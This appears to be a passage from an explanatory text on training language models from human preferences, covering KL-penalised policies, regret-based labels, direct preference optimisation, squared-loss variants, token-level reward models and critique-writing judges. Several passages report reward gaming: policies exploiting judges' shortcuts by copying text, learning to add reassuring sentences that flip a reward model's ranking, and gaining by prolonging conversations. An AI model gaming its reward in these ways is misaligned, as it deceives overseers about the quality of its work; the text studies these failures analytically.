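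The policy still learned the judges' shortcuts. After 60,000 labels on summaries, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the judges preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some judges seem to have checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Collecting new labels during training also helped with summaries, as it had in the Atari games. On one of the two summary data sets, judges preferred the policy trained this way 71 per cent of the time to one trained only with labels on the starting model's responses. In the style tasks, collecting new labels during training made no clear difference.

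Written out in full, the formula for the best policy under this penalty is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the expected penalised reward for one prompt. The result is

λ log Z(x) − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π\*)

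The policy has no effect on Z(x), and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, as it did for segments of equal length. The best policy also stays the same, because the constant multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Two answers that score 3 and 1 therefore have the same effect on training as two answers to another question that score −40 and −42, so a score on its own does not show whether a response is good. Teams still fix the zero point to help the optimiser. OpenAI, for example, shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

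On the grid, adding a constant could keep the delivery vehicle driving forever. That cannot happen here because every episode contains exactly one move.

### One-step reward or optimal advantage

In a real conversation, the user often replies to a response, and the reply becomes part of the next prompt. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that treating each response as the end of the task amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, so that a response's value is its immediate reward, whatever happens later in the conversation. They call this choice unexplained. Comparisons of single responses cannot justify it, because under the partial return model the preference labels contain no information about the discount factor.

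The same training, with the same loss and code, can also be interpreted another way. If judges choose by regret, the network learns the optimal advantage of each response, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account. The highest-scoring response is then the best one at any discount factor.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a program but leaves out the error message. Guessing at a fix has an average reward of 1 and ends the conversation. Asking for the error message has an immediate reward of 0 but allows a later response with a reward of 3. A judge who considers only immediate reward prefers the guess with a probability of 73 per cent. Without discounting, guessing has a regret of 2 and asking has none, so a judge who considers regret prefers the question with a probability of 88 per cent. Training on single responses therefore teaches the chatbot to guess if judges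 consider only immediate reward, and to ask if they consider regret.

The choice of reading has larger consequences if the segments or the training cover many turns:

- **Judges compare stretches of several responses.** With a discount factor of 0, the partial return counts only the first response in each stretch. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, a conference talk, called this nonsensical. The regret model adds up the advantages of all the responses.
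- **The policy trains on whole conversations.** If the scores are rewards, the developer can add them up over the turns, but has to pick a discount factor without help from the labels. If they are advantages, adding them up is unnecessary and brings back the problem of the constant. When a typical response scores +1, a conversation of ten turns earns 10 and one of three turns earns 3, so the chatbot gains by dragging the conversation out.

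A developer might still want a true reward function because it could carry over to users who respond differently. Learning one from regret-based labels again requires the optimal values inside the loss, which Knox and colleagues call an open research problem for language models.

A language model writes one token at a time, but the user does not intervene between tokens. Knox and colleagues therefore treat the token-by-token process as a way of choosing a single action.

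Knox hypothesized that people label responses according to regret. The human evidence for this comes from the delivery task, where people could see most of what would follow, but someone rating a chatbot's answer has to guess what the user will write next. If the conversation ends after one response, regret and immediate reward predict the same choices.

### Direct preference optimisation

The two-stage method trains a reward model and then samples responses throughout the training of the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. They solved the formula for the best policy for the reward:

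r(x, y) = λ log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of π\*, gives

loss = −log logistic(λ log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

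This is the same likelihood as before, with λ times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighting both changes by λ(1 − P). When Rafailov and colleagues left out the factor 1 − P, the language model could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, their method controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or exceeded PPO in the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue.

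The loss depends only on how the gap between the two log-probabilities has changed since the start. The table shows three possible results of training with λ = 0.1:

| | Log-probability of the preferred response | Log-probability of the rejected response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −50 | −45 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response becomes more likely | −48 | −49 | 0.437 |
| Both become less likely | −52 | −55 | 0.371 |
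| Rejected response stays ahead | −49 | −46 | 0.598 |

The policy with the lowest loss produces the preferred response about one-seventh as often as the starting model did. Both responses become less likely, and the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. All three results in the table count as successes by this measure. A low loss limits how far the success rate can fall below the best possible rate. The gap is at most √(2 × excess loss), where the excess loss is the loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could reach. With an excess of 0.005, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. Wills and colleagues stress that the measure does not establish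 that the responses have improved.

### When the two methods agree

The derivation suggests that direct preference optimisation and the two-stage method lead to the same policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this even for judges who do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. Every reward function has the same loss as the policy that is best for it, so the best policy for the loss-minimising reward function also minimises the direct preference optimisation loss. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities and that training finds the minimum.

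Real language models are not that flexible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and produces them with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the labels compare the response with reward 1 to the one with reward 0. Fitting those labels requires raising θ, which makes the best response less likely. With λ = 10, θ rises from 0 to about 0.1, the probability of the best response falls from 33 to 30 per cent, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. Two-stage training with the true rewards would lower θ instead. The paper's remedy adds variables to the loss so that the implied rewards are less constrained by what the policy can express.

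Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the methods are equivalent only if the best policy under the penalty gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This conflicts with the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and the table above shows why the condition seems too strong. Suppose the true rewards differ by 0.2, so that 55 per cent of judges prefer the better response. The starting gap in log-probabilities is −5, and the best policy changes it to −5 + 0.2/0.1 = −3, as in the last row. With unlimited labels, the loss of direct preference optimisation is lowest at the same gap, so the methods agree even though the resulting policy still favours the response most judges reject.

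Yang and colleagues' finding is better described as the condition for the trained model to favour the preferred response. In this example, the difference in reward would have to exceed 0.5. Their own method adds a constraint that pushes the policy to meet this condition.

Neither method can fit preferences that no set of scores reproduces. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds around a triangle, for A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sum is always zero. In the earlier example with log-odds of 1, 1 and −0.5, it is 1.5, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that, if the log-odds and scores are bounded, the excess loss is at least a positive constant times the average square of this sum, so a larger network cannot reduce it below that level.

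### Unanimous labels

When all the labels for a pair agree, training widens the gap between the learned rewards without limit, as in the coin example. Direct preference optimisation then drives the probability of the rejected response to zero, however large λ is. Labels can easily all agree by chance. If 80 per cent of judges prefer a response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and most pairs have only one label.

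Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the two-stage method suffers less because regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting the labels completely. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the penalty still has some effect. Direct preference optimisation lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their solution replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Let h be the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities since the start of training:

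loss = (h − 1/(2λ))²

With λ = 0.1, the target change in the gap is 5. The changes in the table above were 6, 8 and 2, so the squared loss would reduce the first two and increase the third. If only 80 per cent of the labels favour a response, the best value of h is 3 instead of 5.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive this loss by changing what the policy maximises. The usual method in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison, which grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Theirs maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For two responses that start out equally likely, one of which always wins, the results are:

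| λ | Probability of the winner, direct preference optimisation | Probability of the winner, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

Small simulations with three responses confirmed the difference. Direct preference optimisation also gave zero probability to any response that never won, including responses that appeared in very few pairs. The paper left tests on language models to later work.

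### Accuracy and scores at every token

Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of a public set of 80,000 comparisons and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of test pairs the models ranked correctly, for complete responses and the first half of each.

| Weights in the network | Standard, complete | Standard, first half | Scores at every token, complete | Scores at every token, first half | Direct preference optimisation, complete |
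|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% | 78.2% |
| 8 billion | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| 32 billion | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% | 82.6% |

These figures are far above InstructGPT's 72 per cent, but they come from different data, and in modern data sets a language model often supplies some or all of the labels. Accuracy on pairs also depends only on the order of the scores, which is enough for picking a response from a list but not always for training a policy.

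The last column uses the log-ratio from direct preference optimisation as a reward model. It was less accurate at every size, and the gap grew from about 6 to 11 points. A policy can evidently learn from this loss even if its log-ratio does not rank other responses well.

Standard reward models perform close to chance on half-finished responses because their training loss uses only the final output. Nikulkov adds two penalties to this loss. One is the squared difference between each token's output and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighbouring outputs. On average, both are smallest when each output is the expected final score given the text so far. An output then works like a state value, and the difference between neighbouring outputs is the change in expected return from adding one token. In a response that listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place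 of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered afterwards.

The expected score depends on which policy writes the rest of the response, so it may shift as the policy changes. In further tests, the outputs only approximated the true expectation, but they were accurate enough for PPO, which normally trains a second network to estimate values. Using one model for both rewards and value estimates cut peak memory by 27 per cent and the time per step by 19 per cent without making the policy worse. At finding the faulty step in mathematical solutions, the method scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for the best model trained on labels for individual steps.

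### Sensitivity to wording

A reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs and still rely on superficial features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) changes the wording of two responses while keeping their content, and looks for cases where the reward model reverses its ranking. One method finds the words the score is most sensitive to, has a language model replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the ranking flips. Another appends a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. In one example, about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the reward model preferred a wrong date followed by a claim that the response was helpful and safe over the correct date.

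The paraphrasing method searches for failures, so it does not measure how often ordinary rewording would cause them. But training also searches for responses that score highly, and a policy can easily learn to add a reassuring sentence. The paper traces the reversals to particular features inside the network, and suppressing these features corrected many of the rankings without retraining.

### Written judgements and automatic checks

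Developers now have alternatives to a network that outputs one number. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right. For other tasks, a language model can write a critique of both responses and then name the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that models that write critiques are more accurate and robust than models that output only a score.

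In April 2026, Nikulkov still described the Bradley–Terry loss as the standard way to train reward models, and PPO as the most common algorithm for using them. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba, wrote in January 2026 that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had become the main way to train models that write out their judgements. Neither paper measures how much any developer's training relies on each method.

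Models that write critiques can learn from the same pairwise labels without a preference model. Training gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. This maximises the average probability of the labels instead of their likelihood, so a confident mistake is penalised no more than any other. A guessed verdict also gets a reward of 1 half the time, regardless of the critique.

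Wang and colleagues found that many correct verdicts came with critiques that were wrong or missed the main flaw. Among the three models, all older ones, the share was 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a smaller model trained as a judge. A language model assessed each critique by comparing it with one written by a person, so a sound point that the person had not raised could count as a flaw. The best version of this comparison that used only the main points was right in 92 per cent of the 49 cases the researchers checked themselves.

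Adding a reward for agreement with the human critique improved the critiques and the verdicts. Since few data sets contain such critiques, Wang and colleagues trained another network to predict the combined reward for the remaining pairs. That network outputs a single number, but its training minimises squared error instead of the cross-entropy loss.
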